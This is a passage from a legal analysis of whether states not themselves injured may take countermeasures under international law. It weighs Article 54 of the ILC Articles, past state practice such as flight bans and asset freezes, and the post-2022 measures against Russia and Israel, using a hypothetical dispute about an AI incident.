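The neutral reading is the most convincing because it is the one the Commission said it intended. The argument about retorsion shows that the clause must leave open the possibility of measures beyond retorsion, but not that the law already permits them. The restrictive reading wrongly treats words that the Commission chose to avoid prejudging the issue as a decision in H's favour. Even Dawidowicz, who argues that third-state countermeasures are now "part of the reality of international law", calls the text of Article 54 agnostic and bases the argument on practice.

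Later drafting also fits the neutral reading. In 2005 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of leading international lawyers, endorsed countermeasures by non-injured states, but the Commission did not follow it. Asada notes that the Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations contain a similar saving clause, included for similar reasons.

### The project that may leave the question out

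The Commission could return to the subject in its new project on obligations *erga omnes*, but Asada's 2025 proposal would leave countermeasures out as too contentious. Asada accepts that practice continues to accumulate, but says its legality is becoming a more political question. If the Commission follows the proposal, it could confirm that H owes its duty to all states without settling what T may do about a breach.

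The Commission put the topic on its long-term list in 2025, and a transcript of the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) records its chair inviting governments to comment that October. According to the Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*, on 21 November 2025 the committee adopted without a vote a draft resolution that took note of the Commission's new topics, which does not amount to approving Asada's outline.

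The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) reports the decision to take up the topic in one sentence that does not mention countermeasures, so their exclusion is best treated as Asada's proposal rather than the Commission's decision. The Sixth Committee began debating the Commission's latest reports on 26 October 2026, which gave governments a chance to ask for a wider or narrower study.

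The scope could still change. The Commission next meets in April 2027, and an election for its membership is due later that year, so some of the people who settle the scope may not yet be members. A working group of the Sixth Committee is a second forum. According to the UnitedNations, delegates suggested during the 2025 debate on the ILC Articles that the group could discuss the articles that do not yet have consensus. Article 54 is an obvious candidate, and the group is due to meet again in 2028.

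### What T can cite Article 54 for

T's lawyer can cite Article 54 to answer one argument, that Articles 49 to 53 forbid countermeasures by anyone except an injured state. Together with paragraph 6 of the commentary, it also shows that the Commission expected the law to develop, so what states have done since 2001 is relevant. H cannot cite Article 54 as a prohibition.

Neither side can cite Article 54 as the source of a right. If T wrote to H that "Article 54 entitles us to suspend your flights", H could rebut the claim by citing the commentary alone. T should instead write that it is acting under customary international law, at the request of A and B, and that Article 54 leaves its right unaffected. T would then have to prove that customary law gives it that right.

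If the measure is only retorsion, T should not mention Article 54. A ban on H's AI products that breaches no treaty needs no excuse, and if T offered one, H could argue that T itself thought the ban breached a treaty.

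## Weighing state practice from 1978 to 2021

Article 54 gives T no right, so T has to look for one in custom, starting with what other states have done. Many governments have acted against regimes that had done them no harm. Most of those cases do not help T, because the measures were only retorsion.

### A test for each episode

An episode supports T's case only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

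1. Had the target breached a duty that it owed to all states, or to a group that included the responding state?
2. Did the responding state act without being injured itself?
3. Did its measure break a duty that it owed to the target?
4. Is a countermeasure the best legal explanation for what it did?

The fourth question is often the hardest. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, lists the alternatives that a researcher has to exclude, including retorsion, self-defence, the suspension of a treaty after a material breach, and the national security exception in trade law. The International Law Commission saw the same difficulty and wrote in a July 2001 draft of its commentary that the existing practice "may be explained in other ways".

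Two episodes that resemble countermeasures fail as examples because the governments said that circumstances had changed fundamentally, which is a separate ground for suspending a treaty. In 1982 the Netherlands stopped paying Suriname the aid promised by treaty, after the military government there cracked down on its opponents. In 1991 the European Community suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia as fighting resumed, without waiting out the six months' notice.

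### Uganda, Poland, Argentina and Iraq

In the earliest of the Commission's six episodes, in October 1978, the US Congress banned all imports from Uganda and exports of goods and technology to it because Idi Amin's government had committed genocide. The embargo probably breached the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), to which both countries were parties. A countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations, but Congress wrote that the United States should "dissociate itself" from such a government, which is a different aim.

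The next episode involved a clearer breach by the responding states. In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law and then interned many dissidents. The United States suspended the landing rights of the Soviet airline Aeroflot and the Polish airline LOT. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria also suspended LOT's rights. According to the International Law Commission, these states disregarded the suspension procedures in their air treaties.

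It is harder to say which duty to all states Poland had broken, since not every violation of dissidents' rights qualifies. The case against the Soviet Union was weaker still, because Moscow had put pressure on Poland but had not imposed martial law itself. Western governments also relied on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political document that creates no legal duties.

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 breached the ban on aggression. At Britain's request, the other members of the European Community, Australia, New Zealand and Canada imposed trade sanctions, including a temporary ban on all Argentine imports. The sanctioning states invoked GATT's security exception, although Spain and Brazil disputed this. If the exception applied, the import ban did not breach GATT. But the Community also suspended access it had promised Argentina under two separate agreements,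 on textiles and on mutton and lamb, which the exception did not cover. Those suspensions are therefore better evidence for T than the much larger import ban.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, President Bush issued orders against Iraq the same day. The United States and the Community's members imposed trade embargoes and decided to freeze Iraqi assets, with the consent of Kuwait's government. Four days after the invasion the Security Council ordered sanctions, which gave every state another legal basis for acting. The measures taken before then pass the test, although a critic could explain even those as collective self-defence.

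### The United States and South Africa, 1986

The United States and South Africa had signed an air services agreement in Cape Town in 1947 (U.S. Government, *South Africa-Air Transport Services*, 1947). Under Article VI, either government could revoke an airline's permit if the other country's nationals did not substantially own and control the airline, or if the airline broke the applicable rules. The article did not mention the conduct of the airline's government. Under Article XI, either side could end the whole agreement, but only a year after the other side received notice.

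The Senate Foreign Relations Committee drafted a bill that respected this term, so flights would have continued for a year. Senators Sarbanes and Kassebaum then proposed an amendment to stop them far sooner, and Congress included it in the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986*, which also prohibited loans to South Africa. South African Airways challenged the loss of its permit in court. The D.C. Circuit's *South African Airways v. Dole* (1987) records that the Secretary of State delivered the notice on 10 October 1986 and that the airline lost its permit on 16 November. That was 37 days later, when the agreement still had almost eleven months to run.

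Richard Lugar, the committee's chairman, had opposed the amendment because he thought it would violate the agreement. Sarbanes answered that it would not, because South Africa had failed to pursue one of the agreement's objectives, which was to spread the benefits of air travel widely "for the good of mankind". In the court's account, neither senator claimed that the United States could break the agreement because apartheid violated a duty owed to all states.

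The D.C. Circuit did not resolve the disagreement. It assumed for the sake of argument that there was a breach, and ruled against the airline because American law allows Congress to override an earlier agreement. Article 3 of the ILC Articles would have barred that defence against an international claim by South Africa.

Apartheid breached a duty owed to all states, the United States was not itself injured, and revoking the permit early broke the agreement. The alternative explanations are weak. The Security Council had recommended some economic boycotts in 1985, but a recommendation does not normally release a state from a treaty. If Sarbanes was right about the agreement's objectives, either government could have cancelled flights whenever it disapproved of the other country's society, and the requirement of a year's notice would have been pointless.

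The episode therefore passes. The American government said it wanted to encourage South Africa toward "a non-racial democracy", which fits the purpose of a countermeasure. But H can point out that the amendment's sponsor denied any breach, and that a leading opponent thought the breach was simply illegal.

### Europe and Yugoslavia, 1998

During 1998 Serbian forces were attacking ethnic Albanian civilians in Kosovo. On 29 April the Contact Group, in which the United States, Russia and four European countries coordinated their Balkan policy, agreed to freeze the funds that the Yugoslav and Serbian governments held abroad. The next day the British Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, told the House of Commons that only Russia had dissociated itself from the decision (Hansard, 1998). The European Union agreed in June to add a flight ban and put it into law on 7 September through *Council Regulation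 (EC) No 1901/98* (Council of the European Union, 1998).

Britain had a treaty problem much like the American one. The UK Government's *Agreement concerning Air Services* (1960) contains the text that Britain and Yugoslavia signed in February 1959. Under Article 17, the agreement would end twelve months after one government received notice of termination from the other. Article 3 allowed a government to suspend an airline's rights because of who owned the airline or because the airline had failed to follow the rules. Under Article 16, either government could take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both.

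Cook told Parliament in July that "we have now introduced a ban on flights by the Serbian airlines" (Hansard, 1998). Yet when most EU members grounded the Yugoslav airline JAT on 8 September, Britain announced that JAT could keep flying for another year. Before the grounding, JAT had 48 scheduled flights a week to 17 EU cities, according to Serbian Digest's *Grounding Yugoslav Airlines*.

*Britain blocks air sanctions on Serbia* (Butler, 1998) quotes a British spokeswoman who asked how Britain could tell Belgrade to respect its legal obligations and then "fail to observe our own international legal commitments". A senior German source told Butler that Germany would probably face a lawsuit but regarded the sanctions as a political decision. The source added that EU decisions seemed more binding than bilateral agreements. That may be true among EU members, but an EU decision could not take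 away Yugoslavia's rights under a bilateral agreement, because Yugoslavia had never agreed to be bound by EU decisions.

Britain held out for about a week. The Independent reported that a Foreign Office memorandum of 7 September had outraged other EU governments and that the European Commission was about to take Britain to court. Cook then banned the flights immediately. Butler (1998) reports in *Cook in Kosovo climbdown* that the Foreign Office now said conditions in Kosovo were bad enough to outweigh the legal requirement to honour the agreement.

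The International Law Commission quotes a fuller justification, in which Britain cited President Milošević's worsening human rights record and argued that he had forfeited, "on moral and political grounds", Yugoslavia's claim to twelve months' notice. Yugoslavia protested that the measures were unlawful and discriminatory.

The forfeiture argument resembles a countermeasures argument, since it makes the loss of a treaty right depend on the other government's misconduct. But a government that believed it had a legal right to impose the ban would probably not have described its grounds as moral and political. H's lawyer will add that Britain first said the law forbade the ban and, when it later explained its decision, did not say it had been wrong about the law.

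The flight ban passes the test as conduct because the attacks on civilians breached duties owed to all states, the EU members were not injured, and Britain broke Article 17. The Security Council had also not authorized the ban, since it had imposed only an arms embargo.

The asset freeze is weaker evidence, because it is harder to say which duty it broke. A state's property is immune from foreign courts, but lawyers disagree about whether that immunity also protects it from a freeze ordered by a government. The freeze may also have breached investment treaties. Dawidowicz's *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* lists those that Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Bulgaria suspended at the time.

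The flight ban was also easy to reverse. In May 1999 the EU replaced it with a new ban on flights between the Community and Yugoslavia, according to Hansard (1999). In February 2000 the EU suspended this ban for six months. A British minister said this was in response to requests from Serbia's democratic opposition (Hansard 2000).

### Non-Western measures

In the best African example, Burundi's neighbours, including Tanzania and Ethiopia, imposed a trade embargo in 1996 after a coup there, against a background of mass killings. An embargo on a landlocked country probably broke duties on trade and transit. According to Dawidowicz, Botswana told the Security Council that the measures deserved the international community's praise. Four years later, Tanzania and Botswana both criticised the Commission's draft article. The main difficulty with this example is that the neighbours also wanted Burundi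 to restore its parliament and political parties, and it is doubtful that a state owes all others a duty to remain democratic.

In November 2011 the Arab League suspended Syria's membership over its violent repression of protesters, then approved a flight ban, an asset freeze and a trade embargo. Dawidowicz regards the suspension as unlawful on its face, but it was an organization's decision about one of its own members, so it is weak evidence of what individual states may do. The flight ban is more useful to T because it affected rights under an air transport agreement among Arab states. Syria's attacks on civilians breached duties owed to all states, and the Security Council had not authorized any sanctions.

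Dawidowicz also relies on the Friends of the Syrian People, a coalition of states and organizations that France had proposed. In September 2012, sixty members of its sanctions group called on all states to freeze the assets of Syria's central bank and restrict dealings with it. The call shows wide support for a measure that may have breached Syria's immunity, but it does not prove that sixty states froze the bank's assets.

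In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, accusing Qatar of supporting terrorism and breaking agreements with them. This later Arab case is not an example of countermeasures by non-injured states, because the four defended the closure as an ordinary countermeasure by injured states. When Qatar complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, they argued that this defence put the dispute beyond the council's powers. The ICJ rejected that argument in 2020. T should expect similar proceedings if it suspends H's flights, since calling the suspension a countermeasure would not stop a competent body from examining it.

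### Zimbabwe, Belarus and Libya

From 2002 the EU barred President Robert Mugabe and members of his government from entering, froze their assets and cut development aid to Zimbabwe. The entry bans were probably retorsion. The Cotonou Agreement, which governed the aid, allowed the EU to take "appropriate measures" over human rights after consultations, so the aid cut probably complied with the treaty. Only the freeze on a serving president's property is a plausible countermeasure, because international law gives heads of state special protection.

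The Western sanctions against Belarus over its human rights record, which began in 2004, were mostly similar measures. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius and arrested a journalist on board. Within two weeks the EU closed its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines, which probably broke some members' air agreements with Belarus. But Greece and Lithuania, at either end of the route, and Ireland, the airline's home state, could claim to be injured. The episode supports T only to the extent that other members acted without being injured themselves.

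Switzerland and the United States froze Libyan assets in late February 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were firing on protesters. Within about two days the Security Council ordered every state to freeze the assets of Gaddafi and members of his family. As with Iraq in 1990, the first governments to act soon had a UN order to rely on and never had to justify their earlier measures.

### Dawidowicz's survey

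Dawidowicz's 2017 book is the fullest argument that the Commission overlooked much of the practice. It discusses 21 episodes in which states responded to breaches of duties owed to all states, or to all parties to a treaty, with measures that would be unlawful without a legal excuse. The episodes run from developing countries' boycotts of South Africa in the early 1960s to Western measures against Russia after 2014. Sixteen had begun before the Commission finished its work in August 2001, but the Commission listed six.

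One of the additions came after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Denmark, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Switzerland suspended their air agreements with Moscow, although none of them was the airline's home state. It is less clear that the duty not to shoot down civilian aircraft was owed to all states at the time.

Dawidowicz concludes that states have gradually come to recognize a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures against gross and systematic breaches, and that this practice has kept growing. Katselli Proukaki, in *The Problem of Enforcement in International Law*, also disputes the Commission's conclusion and uses examples that earlier writers had not covered. Dawidowicz concedes that the practice is "somewhat obscure", because governments rarely state which legal rule they rely on. Whether their belief in a right can be inferred from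 their conduct is a separate question.

### Three criticisms and the replies

Critics say that the practice is mostly Western, and the survey's chapter headings partly support them. Twelve of the 21 episodes involve only Western states, seven are mixed, and two involve no Western states (the early boycotts of South Africa and the embargo on Burundi). Even in the mixed episodes, some of the non-Western states followed the EU's lead. For example, the survey's index lists Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Georgia among the states that acted against Zimbabwe, but they were aligning themselves with an EU decision.

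Counting the EU's own members separately raises a similar problem. In 1998 the EU had 15 members, but their flight bans implemented one joint decision, which Britain at first resisted on legal grounds. A lawyer who counts this as the practice of 15 states should admit that those states did not reach 15 separate views of the law.

Defenders answer that a general practice need not include every state, and that African and Arab governments have used such measures when a crisis was nearby. These examples show that the practice is not exclusively Western, but they do not establish that it is representative, since Asia and Latin America contributed little to it and many developing countries object to unilateral sanctions in principle.

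The second criticism is that the practice is selective. No comparable measures followed the genocides in Cambodia and Rwanda. But the issue is whether states may take such measures, not whether they must, and a state does not lose a right by choosing not to use it. Selective use does, however, make it easier for H to argue that governments were pursuing foreign policy and choosing targets they already disliked.

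The most damaging criticism is that many of the measures may have been retorsion or simply illegal. Dawidowicz addresses the first possibility by looking for a breach in every episode, which works well for air treaties and less well for asset freezes. The second is harder to answer. Dawidowicz argues that when no other justification is available, a right to third-state countermeasures is needed to explain states' conduct, but this assumes that their conduct was lawful. The German source expected a lawsuit in 1998, which suggests that governments sometimes knowingly break a treaty and accept the risk.

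| Episode | Measure most likely to have broken a duty | Main doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 1978 | American trade embargo | Congress wanted to dissociate the country from genocide | Probably passes |
| Poland and the Soviet Union, 1981 | Landing rights ended without treaty procedures | Which duty to all states had they broken? | Doubtful |
| Argentina, 1982 | Suspension of the textile and meat agreements | The wider import ban may fall under a security exception | Passes in part |
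| Suriname, 1982; Yugoslavia, 1991 | Suspension of aid and cooperation treaties | Governments relied on changed circumstances | Fail |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Suspension of air agreements | Was the duty owed to all states? | Doubtful |
| South Africa, 1986 | Landing rights ended almost eleven months early | The sponsor denied any breach | Passes |
| Iraq, 1990 | Trade embargoes and asset freezes | Possibly self-defence; a UN order followed in four days | Passes briefly |
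| Burundi, 1996 | Neighbours' trade embargo | Partly aimed at restoring democracy | Probably passes |
| Yugoslavia, 1998 | Flight ban without twelve months' notice | Britain gave moral and political grounds | Passes; the asset freeze is doubtful |
| Zimbabwe, from 2002 | Freeze on the president's assets | The rest was retorsion or allowed by treaty | Mostly fails |
| Belarus, 2004 to 2021 | Flight ban of 2021 | Some EU members were injured themselves | Doubtful |
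| Libya, 2011 | Swiss and American asset freezes | A UN order followed within about two days | Doubtful |
| Syria, 2011 | Arab League flight ban; central bank freezes | The League was acting against its own member | Probably passes |
| Qatar, 2017 | Airspace closure | The four states claimed to be injured | Fails |

On this count, four of the Commission's six episodes pass at least in part, and Uganda, Burundi and Syria probably pass too, which is more than H readily concedes. But seven episodes in over thirty years, most of them led by Western states, are weak evidence of a general practice, and the stronger claims for the survey depend on resolving most doubts in T's favour.

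### What would carry over to an AI case

T's case most closely matches past practice in the measure itself, since T wants to suspend an air services treaty, as the United States did in 1986 and Britain did in 1998. T's lawyer can also learn from these precedents to check how much notice the treaty with H requires, on what grounds T may suspend an airline, and whether H can take T to arbitration. If the treaty contains an arbitration clause like Article 16 of the British agreement, T would have to respect it even while suspending the flights.

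T's plan to freeze $500 million of central bank reserves also has precedents in the freezes of Iraqi and Syrian assets. These are less reliable, because a UN order soon covered the Iraqi freeze, and it is still disputed whether freezing a central bank's assets breaches its immunity.

T would not be unusual in moving quickly, since governments acted against Iraq on the day of the invasion and the EU acted against Belarus within two weeks. But everyone could see that Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and by 1986 states had been condemning apartheid for decades. An AI agent might do its damage in an afternoon, and experts might need weeks to establish where it ran and what H knew.

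Dawidowicz observes that joint statements in international bodies usually come before such measures, although the law may not require them. In 2005 the Institut de Droit International went further and proposed that non-injured states act only after "widespread acknowledgment" of the breach. The warning to H would not meet that standard if only H and the sender had seen it.

The written request that T should obtain from A or B also has precedents. Britain asked for the measures against Argentina, and Kuwait consented to those against Iraq. Such a request would distinguish T's case from cases like South Africa's, where the victims were the target state's own population and no injured government could ask for help.

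These episodes differ from T's case most in the kind of wrong committed. In almost every episode that passes or probably passes, the target's own forces or officials had committed aggression, mass killing or racial oppression, or had attacked civilians. None of those episodes responded to a government's failure to supervise a private company. Even if T persuaded a court that custom allows countermeasures against governments like Amin's or Milošević's, it would still have to show that the same right covers a government that ignored a warning about software.

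## Weighing the measures taken since 2022 against Russia and Israel

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, more non-injured states took measures than in any earlier episode. The invasion breached the ban on aggression, an obligation Russia owes to all states, and Russia had not attacked the states that responded, although the United States claims to be injured. T's lawyer will find it harder to show that a given measure broke a duty owed to Russia and is best explained as a countermeasure.

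### Airspace closures

Within a week of the invasion, the EU's members, Britain, Canada and the United States had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, lets a state close its airspace for reasons such as public safety or an emergency. But Article 9 requires the state to treat all foreign aircraft alike, so a ban on Russian aircraft alone probably breaches it. Some closures may also have breached air services agreements between Russia and individual states.

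Article 89 of the Chicago Convention offers a defence, because under it the Convention does not restrict the freedom of action of states affected by a war, "whether as belligerents or as neutrals". Poland, which borders Ukraine, easily qualifies as affected, but Portugal would find this harder to show. Article 89 does not override separate air services agreements, so a state that broke one would still need another defence.

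Russia closed its airspace to airlines from 36 countries and complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization. As of 2025 the EU's members had not argued in reply that their own airspace closures were countermeasures. They may still do so, but until then their closures are evidence of how these governments acted and not of what they believed the law allowed.

T would have more difficulty with the same treaty, because H is not at war with anyone. Article 89 also covers a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the organization, but T could hardly declare an emergency in good faith when it has lost nothing.

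### Trade terms

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally treat each other's goods as well as those of their most favoured trading partner. Canada withdrew this treatment from Russia in early March 2022 and imposed a 35 percent tariff on nearly all Russian goods. On 15 March, 14 WTO members announced that they might do the same. One of the 14 was the EU, which acts for 27 countries, so the announcement covered 40 states.

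They said they would act to protect their "essential security interests", the language of GATT's security exception, which covers measures taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. Russia is badly placed to object, because in 2019 it relied on the same exception to defeat Ukraine's complaint about restrictions on transit through Russia. In 2017, the EU's highest court upheld sanctions on the oil company Rosneft under the security clause of the EU's partnership agreement with Russia.

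If the exception applies, withdrawing trade terms breaches no obligation and does not support T's case. The same is true of most export controls. Travel bans are generally retorsion.

Governments have also adjusted the sanctions for reasons unrelated to Russia's conduct. The International Bar Association's *Russian sanctions* describes how the United States lifted some restrictions on Russian seaborne oil from March to June 2026, after the Iran war pushed up prices and while Russia was still fighting in Ukraine. The easing suggests that Washington saw the restrictions as a tool of foreign policy, though it does not disprove a right to respond.

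### Does immunity protect central bank reserves from governments?

Western governments also froze around €260 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. *How to ensure the implementation of judgments*, Vaughan's September 2026 report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, puts the EU's share at €210 billion. About €190 billion of the total is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

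State immunity prevents one state's courts from judging another state or seizing its property, and its protection of central bank reserves is especially strong. But governments froze Russia's reserves by decree, without a court order, and scholars disagree about whether immunity applies to such decrees.

Tom Ruys argues that immunity applies only to court proceedings, so a freeze by decree would not breach it and may be mere retorsion. Menno Kamminga finds it incongruous that a central bank should be immune from measures taken by a judge but not from those taken by a minister. Philipp Janig, after studying governments' statements on the question, concludes that immunity also covers executive and legislative acts.

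Ingrid Brunk, taking a middle position, thinks a government may freeze reserves by decree but would breach immunity by confiscating them, because confiscation generally involves the courts. Ruys's view best fits the origins of the immunity rule, which states developed to keep foreign judges out of their affairs. Kamminga's objection is a good reason to extend the rule but does not prove that states have done so. Janig's evidence is a stronger objection to Ruys's view because it comes from governments.

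The ICJ may clarify the point in a case that Iran brought against Canada in 2023. Canada had removed Iran's immunity in terrorism cases, and Iran complains of "legislative, executive and judicial measures" against its property since 2012. Reporting in September 2026, Vaughan still expected the Court to examine the issue. But private claimants pursued Iran's property mainly through Canadian courts, so the judges could decide the case without ruling on a freeze that involves no court.

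Daniel Franchini argues that sanctions on a central bank are likely to breach several duties other than immunity, including the ban on intervention and various economic treaties. A freeze on H's $500 million might therefore need an excuse even if Ruys is right, depending on what T has promised H.

### Freezing, confiscating and lending the profits

Vaughan defines freezing as a temporary ban on transferring funds and confiscation as a permanent transfer of ownership. Russia still owns its frozen reserves, so governments could release them as soon as it complied. Freezing therefore satisfies the reversibility condition in Article 49. Confiscation by any state normally fails this condition.

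The EU and the G7 avoided the problem by using only the profits. When Russian-owned securities at Euroclear matured, the freeze prevented Russia from withdrawing the cash. Euroclear invested it and earned billions. The EU considered that Euroclear owed Russia the cash but not the earnings, so the earnings were not sovereign assets. The Council of the EU decided that the assets and the profits should be managed separately (Montoya 2026).

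In May 2024 the Council of the EU assigned the profits from Russia's frozen central bank assets to Ukraine and described this as consistent with "applicable contractual obligations". The profits came to only a few billion euros a year, so in June the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion up front and use future profits to repay the loans. If the profits do not belong to Russia, no government took Russian property and none needed a legal excuse. Philippa Webb, who studied the options for the European Parliament, found it unclear whether the arrangement complied with international law, because that depends on who owns the profits.

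European governments linked the reserves to Russia's legal obligations. According to European Pravda's *EU summit to confirm financial aid plans for Ukraine in 2026-27* (2025), draft conclusions from October 2025 would have kept the assets frozen until Russia stopped its war and compensated Ukraine. Those are the proper aims of a countermeasure. But the draft did not describe the freeze as otherwise unlawful, so its wording is also consistent with retorsion.

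### The EU's decisions of December 2025 and after

The EU had to renew its sanctions every six months by unanimous vote, so a single government could have released Russia's reserves. *EU greenlights indefinite immobilisation of Russian assets* reports that member states agreed in December 2025 to freeze the reserves indefinitely under Article 122, an emergency provision of the EU treaties. The day before, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had openly questioned whether this was legal.

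An indefinite freeze can still count as temporary if the EU will lift it once Russia complies. The choice of Article 122 matters less to T, because a power under EU law could not excuse a breach of Russia's rights, just as it could not excuse the breach of Yugoslavia's rights in 1998.

The indefinite freeze was meant to enable a "reparations loan". The EU would have borrowed the cash at Euroclear and lent it to Ukraine, which would have repaid it only after receiving reparations from Russia. Euroclear would still have owed Russia the full amount, so the Commission could say that it was not confiscating anything. But if Russia had become entitled to its money while Ukraine still had it, Belgium might have had to cover the shortfall.

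The plan failed at the summit of 18 and 19 December. OSW's *A bitter compromise over EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025) reports that leaders agreed instead to lend Ukraine €90 billion interest-free, using money the EU would borrow on the financial markets. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU leaders agree on €90bn loan for Ukraine* (2025) attributes the failure mainly to Belgium, which feared retaliation from Moscow.

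Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain revived the idea in late summer 2026, and 122 members of the European Parliament called for urgent use of the assets on 9 September, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Amid EU push, Council of Europe launches rival bid*. *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported on 3 December that the EU was still divided and that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress.

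Russia's central bank has gone to the EU's courts to challenge the ban on moving its reserves. РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reports that in October the court allowed 12 member states, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part. Those governments can use the case to say whether they regard the freeze as a countermeasure.

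### Resolution 2678

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has called the repurposing of Russian state assets a "countermeasure", a word the EU avoids. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and the Assembly's members come from national parliaments. On 9 September 2026, the Assembly's legal committee unanimously approved a draft resolution that described the repurposing as "a lawful countermeasure under international law". The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 2678 on 30 September. A Ukrainian news digest, h.ua's *ПАРЄ ухвалила резолюцію про спрямування російських активів на компенсації Україні* (2026), confirms that the adopted version takes the same view.

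Under the plan, governments would transfer Russian assets to a fund that pays compensation awarded by the European Court of Human Rights. The Court has found Russia responsible for violations in two cases brought by Ukraine but has not yet set the amounts. The draft gives four reasons why this would be lawful:

- Russia committed aggression.
- The transfer would press Russia to end the war and pay.
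- It would be proportionate, because the awards could not exceed the damage.
- It would be temporary and reversible, because it would last only until Russia paid, and the fund would deduct whatever it gave Ukraine from Russia's debt.

The claim of reversibility is the hardest to accept, because nobody can return the same money once Ukraine has spent it on rebuilding a power station. Vaughan points out that Article 49 requires reversibility only "as far as possible", and that Russia's debt would fall by the amount paid. That deduction prevents Russia from paying twice. But a countermeasure is supposed to induce the wrongdoer to pay its debt, and here other governments would pay it with the wrongdoer's money. The argument would be stronger if those governments promised to replace the assets if Russia later paid from another source.

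Vaughan also cites Articles 48 and 54 of the ILC Articles to argue that non-injured states may take countermeasures, which goes further than the saving clause in Article 54. Vaughan is more cautious elsewhere, acknowledging that some European governments doubt the plan would survive a challenge before the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal. If it failed, they might have to repay the money they had diverted. The Dutch government's advisory committee on international law also thought such measures vulnerable to challenge, although an expert panel at the International Institute for Strategic Studies considered them lawful.

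A late amendment complicates the legal case further. It extended the proposed fund from Ukraine's cases to every judgment against Russia, according to *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Grigory Vaypan. Russia already owes more than €3.3 billion under such judgments, much of it to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Aggression against Ukraine cannot justify taking assets to pay those shareholders. Vaypan notes, however, that the Assembly wants the central bank's reserves set aside for awards to Ukraine.

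Vaypan, who gave evidence to the committee, argues that this approach has the strongest legal basis of any proposal for using the reserves, because Russia accepted the jurisdiction of the court that makes the awards. That is an advantage over the EU's loan, but T lacks it because no court has ordered H to pay A and B.

The resolution is also weak evidence of custom. Members of the Assembly do not speak for their governments, and its calls do not bind those governments. The Assembly had taken the same position in 2024 and 2025, and no European government had transferred the reserves as a result. T would gain far more if the Committee of Ministers, where the governments are represented, adopted the countermeasures argument.

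### What the restraint over confiscation shows

Brunk argues that governments badly want Russia's reserves but have not taken them because the law does not allow it. H will adopt this reading and add that if states believed non-injured states had a right to take countermeasures, they would have used it in a case this clear.

T can reply that they had other reasons to hold back. Belgium feared retaliation, and in May 2024 Russian courts had already ordered the seizure of almost €800 million in assets from Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and UniCredit after disputes over sanctions. Governments also worried that foreign investors would move their money elsewhere. The legal doubts may have concerned national law, EU law or the permanence of confiscation rather than whether a non-injured state may act at all.

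T explains the motives better, but H does not have to prove that a prohibition exists, because T is claiming an exception. Restraint that governments never explained in legal terms does not help establish that exception. At most, the episode counts against confiscation. It has little bearing on a flight ban or a freeze, which governments imposed quickly and have largely maintained.

### Who joined and who objected

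In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression. Only about 40 to 50 imposed sanctions, and most of those were European states or close allies of the United States. Singapore was an exception. It rarely imposes sanctions without a Security Council decision, but it restricted exports and dealings with Russia's central bank.

The states that condemned the invasion but imposed no sanctions may have considered them lawful but unwise, though their votes do not show this. Several governments objected to sanctions in general terms. Brazil, Bolivia, Kenya and Syria urged caution in February 2022. Bangladesh later told the General Assembly that neither economic sanctions nor countermeasures could "bring good to any nation". China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly feared that confiscating Russia's reserves would set a precedent.

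These objections vary in legal weight. Bangladesh's statement is mainly about policy, since a government can consider a measure harmful without considering it illegal. The fear of a precedent suggests that some governments did not think existing law already allowed confiscation, but does not show what they thought about less drastic measures. The 141 votes are therefore strong evidence that Russia committed a wrong, but very little evidence of what non-injured states may do about it.

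### Measures against Israel

Some governments that did not join the measures against Russia have acted against Israel since the war in Gaza began in October 2023. In an advisory opinion of July 2024, the ICJ found that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and that Israel had breached duties owed to all states, including the duty to respect Palestinian self-determination. Israel rejected the opinion and, in a separate case, denies South Africa's accusation of genocide.

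Malaysia barred Israeli-flagged ships from its ports in December 2023, citing "massacre and brutality against Palestinians". It has reportedly said that it does not recognize unilateral sanctions. But foreign merchant ships have no general right to enter another country's ports, so the ban was probably retorsion unless it breached a trade rule against discrimination. Malaysia could therefore impose it without contradicting the view that only the Security Council may suspend a state's legal rights.

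Turkey went much further and in May 2024 stopped all trade with Israel, worth about $7 billion a year, saying trade would not resume until Israel allowed enough humanitarian aid into Gaza. The two countries had a free trade agreement dating from the 1990s, and Israel's foreign minister accused Turkey of ignoring international trade agreements. Turkey had earlier declined to join the Western sanctions on Russia, saying it follows only UN sanctions.

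Turkey's trade ban has the structure of a countermeasure, because Turkey promised to lift it once Israel changed its conduct. Turkey could also defend the ban under GATT's security exception, as Western governments did with their tariffs on Russia. That defence is less obvious for Turkey, which is neither a party to the war nor a neighbour of Israel. But the exception refers to an emergency in international relations and does not require the state invoking it to be fighting.

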